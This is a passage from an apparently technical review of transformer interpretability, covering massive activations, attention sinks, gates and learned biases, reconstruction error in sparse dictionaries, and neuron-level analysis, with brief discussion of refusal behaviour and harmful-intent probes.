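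They tested this by zeroing the largest activations and then making small changes to the model's input, designed to change its predictions. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing these activations reduced the share of predictions that survived the attack from 59.4% to 2.0%, while zeroing four random activations left it at 57.3%. In Pythia-160M, the share fell from 6.6% to 1.0%, but that model had hardly any resistance to begin with. Accuracy without an attack fell as well, from 63.5% to 26.0% in the Shakespeare model, so part of the instability may come from general damage to the model. The proof also applies only where a massive activation dominates the vector, which happens at very few tokens in language models, so it doesn't directly explain why predictions at other tokens would be more stable.

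The same study found massive activations in networks that aren't transformers, including an image classifier with no attention. The massive activations in that classifier can't be there to support attention sinks.

For some behaviours, massive activations seem to make no difference. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) looks for directions that represent negation in Gemma models across four languages. A single massive dimension made the directions for different languages look much more alike, but zeroing it didn't change the results when the researchers intervened on negation.

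Shi and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a safety test. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on safety data, then masked dimensions of the first token's input to the attention block in the layer where massive activations emerge. On XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, the score rose from 66.2 to 74.0 with 70% of the dimensions masked, and to 79.8 with all of them masked. The score on Sorry-Bench, where lower values mean less compliance with unsafe requests, hardly changed (3.2 without the mask and 3.0 with all dimensions masked). Changing a single layer's input from one nearly constant token can apparently shift how readily a model refuses.

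The experiment doesn't isolate massive activations, though. The mask selects dimensions by their normalisation weights, not by the size of their activations, and the full mask removes everything that attention reads from the first token in that layer. Shi and colleagues compared the mask with random ones on general benchmarks but not on the refusal tests. The effect also depends on how they apply the mask. When they fine-tuned the model with all dimensions masked, its Sorry-Bench score rose to 10.5, meaning it complied with more unsafe requests.

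## Why do attention sinks form, and what do they change?

Massive activations affect other tokens only through attention, and the tokens that have them are usually also attention sinks. According to Su and colleagues, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. That token's value vector is usually small, so attending to it moves little information. It still changes what the model computes, because weight on the sink leaves less for other tokens.

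### A head with nothing to report

Suppose an attention head detects apostrophes, and it processes a text of 100 tokens that has none. Softmax can't give every token a weight of zero. If all 100 tokens score 0, each gets a weight of 1%, and the head adds the average of 100 irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream.

A sink prevents this. For simplicity, suppose each value vector is a single number, 0 for the first token and 1 for every other token.

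| Case | Weight on the first token | Weight on the apostrophe | Weight on all other tokens | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apostrophe, first token scores 0 | 1% | – | 99% | 0.99 |
| No apostrophe, first token scores 8 | 96.8% | – | 3.2% | 0.03 |
| One apostrophe scoring 12, first token scores 8 | 1.8% | 98.1% | 0.1% | 0.98 |

With the sink, the head is nearly silent until an apostrophe appears. If $a$ is the weight on the sink and $v_s$ is its value vector, the head's output is

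$$o = a\,v_s + (1 - a)\,\bar{v}$$

where $\bar{v}$ is what the head would output if the sink weren't there. When $v_s$ is close to zero, the sink's only effect is to multiply everything else by $1 - a$. In the second row, it reduces the weight on each of the other tokens from 1% to about 0.03%, without changing how they compare with one another. Someone looking at the attention weights would see 97% of the attention going to a token that contributes nothing.

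Real sinks look much like this. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key vectors are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which is enough to give the first token the highest attention score.

### Evidence that softmax is responsible

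The same study trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters outside the embeddings, and varied the attention mechanism. It counted sink heads, again using a threshold of 0.3 for average attention to the first token.

| Attention | Heads with a sink at the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, weights free to add up to anything | 0.4% | 3.70 |
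| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to add up to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Softmax with a learned extra key whose value is zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Softmax with a learned extra value but no extra key | 17.5% | 3.73 |

A sigmoid turns each attention score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. Sinks disappeared with sigmoid attention but returned when the weights had to add up to one. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to unnormalised sigmoid attention reduced the share of sink heads from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

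The extra key in the fourth row is a learned bias that every query can attend to. It replaced the first token as the sink in 73% of heads, which is good evidence that the first token normally acts as a key bias. The researchers then gave the extra key a fixed non-zero value. When this value was large, the sink mostly moved back to the first token, presumably because attending to the extra key now added something unwanted to the output.

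Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require a sink. In the paper's task, each text has an opening marker, one trigger token at a random position, and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker, and everywhere else it must output zero. For a one-layer softmax model's worst-case error to approach zero, its attention weight on the marker must approach 1 at every non-trigger position.

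The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model gives noticeable weight to ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero. Those tokens' value vectors must then be close to zero. But the model uses the same value vectors at the trigger, where it must output their average. Only the marker can have a value of zero without causing an error there. ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't require the weights to sum to one, can solve the task perfectly without a sink.

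For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at some position. The task also requires idle output to be almost exactly zero, whereas a real model can probably tolerate a little noise from an idle head. Still, some real heads behave similarly. Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. Ran-Milo also cites a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

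### Why is it usually the first token?

Attention heads have to put weight somewhere, but that doesn't explain why the sink is nearly always at the start. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this to tokens with massive activations, whose near-constant keys lie within only one or two dimensions. In sink heads, the other tokens' queries are closer to these near-constant keys than to ordinary keys, while in other heads they are about equally far from both.

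If this is right, a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the others. When the researchers increased each head from 8 to 128 dimensions, the share of sink heads rose from 4.1% to 46.0%. But the models with larger heads also predicted text better, and better-trained models generally had more sinks in these experiments, so head size may not account for the whole increase.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace the cause further back, to how attention averages value vectors. The first token's attention output is just its own value vector, whereas every later token's output is an average of several. If the tenth token averaged ten independent vectors equally, its output would have about a third of the standard deviation ($1/\sqrt{10}$). They argue that the first token's unusually high variance activates a few powerful neurons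 in an early MLP, and that these neurons create the massive activations that produce the sink.

In Llama-2-7B, preventing the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it turned that token into a new sink. Amplifying the difference between its attention output and the average output also made it a sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not, so a longer vector alone isn't enough to create a sink.

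The account also fits what happens when a text repeats one token. Averaging identical vectors doesn't reduce their variance, so every copy should look like a first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that in Mistral and Llama models, all the copies develop massive activations and the attention spreads among them. The share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from over 90% to zero.

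Other results from the same study are harder to explain by averaging alone. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink mostly moved to the second token, even though the first token still attended only to itself. When they put the same token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink moved to that position. Causal attention apparently makes the first token the easiest token to use as a sink, but the training data can move the sink elsewhere.

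Li, Jiang and colleagues also propose a remedy: normalising each head's output separately. In models with 152 million parameters, this suppressed sinks and lowered the validation loss from 2.78 to 2.74 on average over four runs. They attribute the improvement to restoring equal variance across positions. However, the change also prevents a sink from switching a head off, because normalisation scales the head's near-zero output back up to full strength. That, rather than equal variance, may be why the sinks were suppressed.

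### Separating sinks from massive activations

In both accounts, massive activations lead to sinks in today's models. Shi and colleagues go further and argue that massive activations, not softmax, cause sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models from scratch and found that sinks and massive activations can each occur without the other.

| Change to the standard model | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
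|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| A second normalisation step after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| A squashing function instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the current input | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |

The model with the squashing function had the most sinks and almost no massive activations. It still used the first token as a sink but made that token's key stand out in some other way. The model trained only on later positions had few sinks, yet its largest activation was ten times as large as the standard model's.

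Massive activations are therefore one way to build a sink, and some trained models depend on them, as the clamping experiment showed for Llama-3-8B.

### Secondary sinks

Some sinks appear only partway through the network. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, searched for these in 11 model families. They fed the models long solutions to competition mathematics problems and looked for tokens whose residual stream pointed in almost the same direction as the first token's (cosine similarity above 0.95).

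Secondary sinks appeared mainly in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen. Llama-3.1, CodeLlama and Mathstral had none. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 75 tokens across 30 solutions behaved normally up to layer 22, where an MLP turned their representations towards the first token's direction. Secondary sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers and were often digits, punctuation or line breaks. They tended to appear where the first-token sink was weakest, so they may compensate for that weakness.

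Training on mathematics seems to make secondary sinks far more common. The researchers counted 7 in Qwen2-7B and 68,709 in Qwen2-Math-7B on the same 30 solutions. They suggest that secondary sinks support reasoning, but they didn't test how the sinks affect the models' answers. Excluding the first token or special tokens from an analysis wouldn't exclude these sinks.

### What do sinks do for the model?

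The simplest view is that a sink is a harmless no-op, a place for a head to put attention when it has nothing to add. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) supports this for vision-language models, where some image patches act as sinks. In models with full attention throughout, when such a sink was removed, the attention it had received moved to the sink in the text rather than to the relevant part of the image, and the answers stayed nearly the same. This shows that one sink can replace another, but it doesn't show that the model could work without any sinks.

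Another view is that the sink acts as a switch, keeping a head off until something relevant appears, as in the apostrophe example. The gating experiments favour this view. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sinks nearly disappeared when each head had a gate that depended on the current residual stream. When the gates were the same for every input, or depended only on a token's position, 41% of heads had a sink. A substitute for the sink evidently has to respond to the text. The no-op and switch views are compatible, since the sink itself can contribute nothing while the amount of attention on it controls how much the head contributes.

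Sun, Canziani and colleagues also argue that sinks bias heads towards short-range context. Apart from the sink, sink heads mostly attend to nearby tokens, and weight on the first token reduces the influence of other distant tokens. Their evidence is that the share of sink heads fell from 46% to 13% in the model trained only on later positions. But sinks may be less necessary at late positions for another reason, which is that a head that spreads its attention evenly over 2,000 tokens outputs much the same average on every text, and other parts of the model can learn to offset it. Over five tokens, the average varies much more between texts.

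Finally, a sink may carry a useful signal. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes no-op sinks from broadcast sinks, which send the same non-negligible vector to many tokens. The two look identical in a map of attention weights, so the researchers tell them apart by measuring the length of the sink's value vector and checking whether the head's outputs at different tokens are nearly all multiples of one vector.

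DINOv2, a family of image models, has both no-op and broadcast sinks. In the largest version, no-op sinks were concentrated in the early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal. Broadcast sinks were in deeper layers and had value vectors of normal length. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero hardly changed the model's final representations, but preventing other tokens from attending to the sink was disruptive. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution also had a clear effect.

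These results may not carry over to language models, because every patch in an image model can attend to every other patch, while the first token in a language model never receives information from the rest of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) mentions the idea that a model uses a sink to store information for later use. An opening marker can't store information about the text that follows, since its value vectors are the same in every text. It can at most supply a fixed vector, added more strongly at some tokens than at others. A sink later in the text, such as a full stop or a secondary sink, could hold information about what came before it.

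### Removing sinks from a trained model

Shi and colleagues argue that sinks carry beneficial signals, since removing them completely does harm. Besides the refusal tests, they measured how masking the first token's input to attention affects Qwen3-4B's average score on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Share of dimensions masked | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 64.4 |
| 10% | 64.9 |
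| 70% | 64.6 |
| 100% | 37.9 |
| 100%, with the mask also in place during fine-tuning | 62.2 |

The evidence that full removal hurts is much stronger than the evidence that partial weakening helps. Full masking reduced scores on several of the benchmarks to about the level of random guessing, whereas the best partial mask added only half a point. Older work on memory-saving methods also found that removal hurts. If a model can attend only to the most recent tokens, its perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens drop out, and keeping four of them prevents this.

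The damage could occur even if the first token carries no useful signal. Masking the token's whole input removes its value vector, but it also sets its key to zero, so the token can no longer attract attention as before. Heads that should contribute nothing may then start adding irrelevant averages of other tokens' value vectors to the residual stream. Researchers could separate these effects by zeroing only the first token's value vectors and leaving the attention weights unchanged.

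This result is compatible with the finding by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that gated models with few sinks predict text just as well. Their models learned from the start without relying on sinks, while Qwen3-4B had already adapted its other weights to one. The last row of the table supports this explanation, because fine-tuning with the full mask recovered most of the lost performance. A model can therefore learn to predict text without sinks, even though some trained models depend on them. However, the evidence that the gated models perform just as well is based on perplexity, which could miss damage to less common behaviours.

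### Replacing sinks with gates or learned biases

Some recent models have an explicit substitute for the sink. In the two open-weight gpt-oss models of 2025, each head has a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax, as described in OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card. With a bias $b_h$ for head $h$, the attention weights become

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b_h) + \sum_{w \le i} \exp(s_{iw})}$$

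The weights on the tokens no longer have to add up to 1. If $b_h$ is 8 and all 100 tokens in the apostrophe example score 0, the weights add up to 0.032. MIT HAN Lab, whose earlier work on sinks inspired the design, explains that a head can now attend to no token.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, uses gates instead. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number computed from the current token, so the output can be near zero whichever tokens the head attends to. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no attention sinks in models trained with gates on 3.5 trillion tokens. By September 2026, designers were also combining gated attention with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a design with three linear-attention layers for every gated full-attention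 layer.

These designs should make attention easier to interpret. In gpt-oss, the share of attention that doesn't go to tokens shows how idle a head is. The bias has no value vector, so unlike a token, it can't carry a hidden signal. In a gated model, the gate shows whether a head is on, but it is also one more nonlinear step to explain.

An analyst who sees no sink at the first token still has to check for a shared signal elsewhere. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* trained models with learned key biases, and removing those biases after training significantly reduced performance, so the models had come to depend on the biases instead of on the first token. Fesser and colleagues found that gates eliminated no-op sinks in image models but increased the number of broadcast sinks. Registers, which are extra tokens meant to absorb the attention, became sinks of both kinds.

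### What frozen attention hides

Attribution graphs, which freeze the attention weights, show what a sink contributes through its value vector but not how it affects the rest of the head's output. In the apostrophe example, when the text has no apostrophe, the first token's contribution is its weight times its value, or 0.968 × 0 = 0, so pruning would remove it from the graph. Deleting the first token wouldn't change the head's output if the weights stayed frozen, but would raise it from 0.03 to 1 if the weights could readjust.

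A graph also can't show what turns a head on or off. Suppose the text does contain an apostrophe, and some latent changes the query so that the first token's score rises from 8 to 14. The apostrophe's weight would fall from 98% to 12%, nearly turning the head off. The latent acts only through the attention scores, so the graph would show a weak contribution from the apostrophe but no arrow for the latent's effect on it.

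## What is in the reconstruction error?

An attribution graph leaves out what happens inside attention, but it includes error nodes for whatever the dictionary missed. From the graph, an analyst can see how strongly an error node influences the output and which latents it feeds, but not what the node represents or what produced it.

### Dropping the error or keeping it

Researchers who build circuits out of latents can drop the part of each activation that the dictionary misses. Ameisen and colleagues tested the effect by replacing the MLP blocks of an 18-layer research model with a transcoder's reconstructions, leaving attention unchanged, and comparing the most likely next token with the original model's. With their largest dictionary, of 10 million latents, the top tokens matched on about half the prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it used only prompts that the original model got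 right with less than 80% confidence. But errors also accumulate, because each layer's latents are computed from an input that earlier reconstructions have already distorted.

Marks and colleagues keep the error as a node in the circuit and can ablate it like any other node. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupts the model. The interpretable part of such a circuit therefore works only when the error nodes are kept.

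Ameisen and colleagues also add the error back, as a fixed vector for each token and layer of one prompt. The rebuilt model's exact match on that prompt therefore isn't evidence that the latents explain anything. If a researcher suppresses an early latent, the real model's later activations and reconstruction errors change, but the fixed vectors don't. When the researchers made the same changes in the rebuilt model and the real one, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over more layers. They suspect that the frozen normalisation makes the sizes of the effects differ so much. The fixed errors probably contribute as well.

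Since error nodes have no incoming arrows, a single missing latent can stop a trace. Suppose latents for "Copenhagen" in layers 3, 4 and 5 pass a signal along, and the dictionary lacks the one in layer 4. The latent in layer 5 then appears to get its input from an error node. An analyst working back from the output never reaches the latent in layer 3, even though it has a good label.

### Completeness and replacement scores

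Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from sources other than errors. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is based on paths traced back from the output, each of which ends at either a prompt token or an error node. It is the share of these paths, weighted by strength, that end at a token.

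The replacement score is usually lower because a path has to avoid error nodes at every step. If every node gets 90% of its input from non-error nodes, 73% of the influence remains after three steps back towards the tokens, and 53% after six.

This helps explain why cross-layer transcoders do better than per-layer ones. A latent in a per-layer transcoder contributes only to its own layer's MLP output, while one in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers, so a signal needs fewer steps. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. On another prompt, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The difference in path length is almost enough to produce that gap, since $0.80^{2.3}$ is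 about 0.60 and $0.78^{3.7}$ is about 0.40.

Some of the gain may come from skipping steps that the real model takes. On the prompt about capitals, the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen latents and a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph merged the Copenhagen latents into the first layer, and the loop disappeared. If the real model has that loop, the cross-layer graph describes the model less faithfully despite its better score.

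Newer dictionaries still leave a sizeable reconstruction error. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders and gives scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares giving each layer a fixed budget of active latents with letting a model's layers share one budget.

| Source | Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt | Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
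| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt | Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| *CLT-Forge* | Cross-layer transcoders | About 0.95 | About 0.8 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Fixed budget per layer | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Budget shared across layers | 0.902 | 0.617 |

The models and prompts differ between sources, so only comparisons within a source are reliable. A higher replacement score also doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate dictionary. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction of the four designs but the second-best replacement score, because its 452 active latents per token gave influence more paths that bypass the errors.

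Scores also depend on how much of the graph an analyst keeps. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the pruned nodes as errors. For one acronym prompt, their default pruning gave a completeness of 0.70, and a looser setting gave 0.87. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a further variant on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and graphs. This variant credits only latents that somebody has put into a labelled group. None of these versions counts influence that runs through attention scores, because the graphs freeze attention.

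### A refusal with no traceable origin

A dictionary can fail almost completely on some prompts without its average score showing it. The clearest known case is the scrambled request for password-stealing software that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, where almost everything on the scrambled words was reconstruction error. The dictionary for this model had 30 million latents and still left an average normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

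The model must have picked up something from those words that led it to refuse, and the dictionary had almost no latents for it. The graph can't show whether the model deciphered the request and recognised that it was harmful, or reacted to the strange spelling. The difference matters for safety, because a model that reacts to the spelling might also refuse harmless scrambled requests and comply with harmful ones disguised in another way.

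This is a single prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues traced many other mechanisms despite the error nodes. They attribute errors partly to dictionaries that are too small to have a latent for every concept the model represents. If that were the whole explanation, researchers could trace where the refusal came from by using a large enough dictionary.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed study of what the error contains. They started from an OpenAI team's finding, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, that as SAEs got larger, their error shrank along a predictable curve that levelled off above zero. The OpenAI team speculated that some of a model's activations have a denser structure than an SAE can capture.

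Engels and colleagues examined SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and tried to predict the error from the original activation using linear regression. One regression predicted the size of the error and another predicted the whole error vector. Leaving out constants, these are

$$\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 \approx a \cdot x \qquad\qquad \varepsilon(x) \approx Bx$$

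where $a$ is a learned vector and $B$ a learned matrix, each the same for every token.

The first regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size, which is surprising because that size depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token, the length of the activation and the number of active latents, did much worse except in the first few layers. The second regression explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, typically about half.

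Shrinkage explains only part of why the SAEs' errors are predictable. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations, and an error that simply pointed along the activation would be easy to predict. But the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations.

The tokens that a small SAE reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that a larger SAE reconstructed poorly. The study used ordinary text, but if the same holds for scrambled requests, they may remain among the worst-explained inputs even with a much larger dictionary.

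### Linear and nonlinear error

A missing latent would produce an error that is linearly predictable from the SAE's input $x$. Suppose the model represents some concept along a unit direction $d$, and the SAE has no latent for it. The SAE then misses roughly $(d \cdot x)\,d$ on every token, which a fixed matrix can compute from $x$. Other mistakes are not linear in $x$. For example, if a latent's threshold is 1, the SAE loses a value of 0.9 completely but keeps a value of 1.1, so no fixed multiplier gives the right error for both.

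Engels and colleagues call the predictable part, $Bx$, linear error and the rest nonlinear error. They tested whether the two differ in kind by comparing how each changes as SAEs grow, training new SAEs on each, and measuring how each affects the model's predictions. To train the new SAEs, they used errors from an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size.

| | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
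|---|---|---|
| Change as the SAE gets larger, with the same number of active latents (middle layers) | Shrinks | Stays about the same |
| Share of variance that a new SAE leaves unexplained | 54% | 59% |
| Interpretability of the new SAE's latents | About 5 percentage points higher | Lower |
| Effect on the model's loss | In proportion to its size, or slightly more | In proportion to its size |

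Only the linear error shrinks as SAEs get more latents, which suggests that it contains concepts the smaller SAEs hadn't learned. Across the 329 SAEs in the study, the size of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation. That fits the idea that nonlinear error isn't a sum of separate concepts that additional latents could capture.

The retraining evidence is weaker because it comes from one SAE and the difference between 54% and 59% is small. Both new SAEs left more than half of their target unexplained, so the linear error can't be just a collection of rare latents that a second dictionary would easily find. Engels and colleagues interpret the regression results as a sign that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces, and they expect some linear error to remain even in very large SAEs. If a frequency penalty pushes a dense direction out of the latents,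 part of it would probably end up in the linear error.

The researchers replaced the activations in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction, which increased the model's loss. They then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error and measured how much of that increase this reversed. Each part reversed about as much as expected from its size, so both affect the model's predictions.

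Engels and colleagues also describe an earlier dispute about SAE errors. Wes Gurnee found that these errors damage predictions more than random vectors of the same length, and called them pathological. Other researchers later tested random vectors that pointed along the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. SAE errors seem to do about as much damage as other changes that resemble real differences between activations.

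### Shrinking the nonlinear error

Encoder mistakes, such as badly placed thresholds, seem to be a minor cause of nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions but used a slower search algorithm to choose the active latents for each token. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

SAEs on the preceding components helped more. Their outputs predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error in one layer-20 SAE, and 6% to 10% of its total error. Researchers could use these predictions to add some incoming arrows to an error node and continue a trace past it, though most of the error would still have no known source.

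The researchers also suggest adding a small dense component to the dictionary for subspaces that SAEs fail to learn. The skip connections that McDougall and colleagues later built into some of Gemma Scope 2's transcoders are similar, since they compute the same kind of function as $Bx$. Training minimises squared error, so by convergence it should have removed any part of the error on the training data that is linearly predictable from the input. But that part moves into the skip matrix, which is unlabelled, so an attribution graph could get a better score without anyone understanding more of the model.

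### What the 2024 study leaves out

Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 positions of every text to avoid the effect of position, because earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct. About 247,000 activations remain, but none come from the first token, where most massive activations and attention sinks occur. Many user requests, including the scrambled one, are shorter than 200 tokens, so the results may not describe the errors on them.

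The regressions can't detect a constant error either. They include a bias term, and the share of variance explained measures only how errors differ from their average. Adding the same vector to the SAE's error on every token would leave the reported percentages for the error vector unchanged. The decoder bias normally absorbs such a vector, but not when an auditor uses an old SAE on a fine-tuned model. The auditor could look for a constant shift by comparing the average error over many tokens before and after fine-tuning.

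### Comparing probes on activations and on latents

An auditor can also ask whether the error contains something specific, such as information about whether a request is harmful. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, using labelled examples, to detect a concept. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a vector $w$, and its score splits exactly into two parts:

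$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mathrm{SAE}(x) + w \cdot \varepsilon(x)$$

Suppose a probe's score is on average 4 points higher on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and the reconstruction accounts for 3 of those points. The remaining point comes from the error, so an analyst who reads only the latents can't see it.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared ways of probing for harmful intent in user prompts. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt that weren't in their training data. Probes that used a limited number of SAE latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Probes on the full reconstruction also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the raw activations.

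The result for the full reconstruction is the best evidence about the error, because the two probes have inputs of the same size and differ only in whether the error is included. Probes on latents could do worse for other reasons. For example, a probe limited to 20 latents may miss a concept that the dictionary has spread over 100. A method can also do worse than a trained classifier when no information is missing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons, which have no reconstruction error, to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

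Even if a probe accurately detects information in the reconstruction error, the model may not use that information. Probes also work only for concepts that someone has labeled, so they can confirm that the error contains information about harmful intent, but not what else it contains.

### Returning to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued for studying individual MLP neurons again, which requires no dictionary. An MLP block's output is exactly the sum of one fixed vector per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, plus any bias, so there is no reconstruction error. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) accordingly finds that attribution graphs built from all of a model's neurons have a replacement score of 1.0.

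Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that neurons mix unrelated concepts far less than most of the field believes. Cammarata splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activations, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations one counts.

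*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token "John".

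A graph containing every neuron is far too large to read, so analysts leave most neurons out, and the omitted neurons become a new kind of error. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also tested graphs limited to between 10 and 100 active units. At that size, transcoders from Gemma Scope had higher replacement scores than neurons, though TopK transcoders didn't.

### Always-active neurons

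*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs at a time, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

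This model also has a shared expert, which runs on every token whatever the router chooses. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the test left this expert untouched. With its neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, which implies that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons per layer. More than half of the neurons that survived the cut were therefore in the shared expert, and the test didn't examine whether the model could do without them. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The author is pseudonymous and this is a first post, but the 18% figure is a simple count that others can easily check.

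The same post tested 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even a small share can be far more neurons than an analyst can read.

Many neurons are also always active in a weaker sense. SiLU shrinks strongly negative inputs but doesn't set them to zero, so nearly every neuron in a gated MLP adds at least a little on every token. A neuron with average activation $\bar{a}$ and output vector $w$ adds $\bar{a}\,w$ on average, and over thousands of neurons these small additions could sum to a substantial constant. Setting the weak activations to zero removes this constant along with everything that varies, so the 2.9% covers both. Setting them to their averages instead, and comparing the two losses, would show how much the constant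 matters.

Tigges and colleagues report that the model depends more on a neuron's strong activations than on its weak ones, and that their descriptions also fit the strong ones better. The descriptions therefore explain steady, weak activity least. Filtering neurons by meaning can also remove this activity. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* traced distress in Gemma 3 27B through its neurons and had Claude Haiku keep only those that clearly related to apology or distress. A neuron that supported the behaviour on every prompt but had no such label would have dropped out of the circuit, even though the neurons themselves leave no reconstruction error.

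## What can a bias or a learned constant change?

A bias term is a constant stored in the model's weights, unlike the constant that the weak activity of thousands of neurons may add up to. It carries no information about the input, but it can change how the model responds to every input. In several experiments since 2025, researchers froze every original weight, trained only a few added constant vectors, and got most of the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

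### Biases in current models

GPT-2 has biases in nearly all of its linear layers. Llama has none, and many later models followed it, since biases add parameters and memory traffic for little apparent benefit. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, notes that Alibaba's Qwen2 added biases to the query, key and value projections of Llama's design. Qwen3 removed them and normalised the queries and keys instead, to keep training stable. *ViT-5* (2026) made the same change in an image model and found that the normalisation worked better without the biases.

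Other developers kept attention biases. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss and GLM-4.5 as models that have them. gpt-oss also has a softmax bias in each head. The *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue, includes several models from October and November 2026 with learned attention sinks or a learned bias for the relative position of two tokens.

What a bias does depends on where the model adds it.

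| Bias added to | What it adds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | $b_q \cdot k_j$ to the score of each token $j$ | The head favours certain keys on every input |
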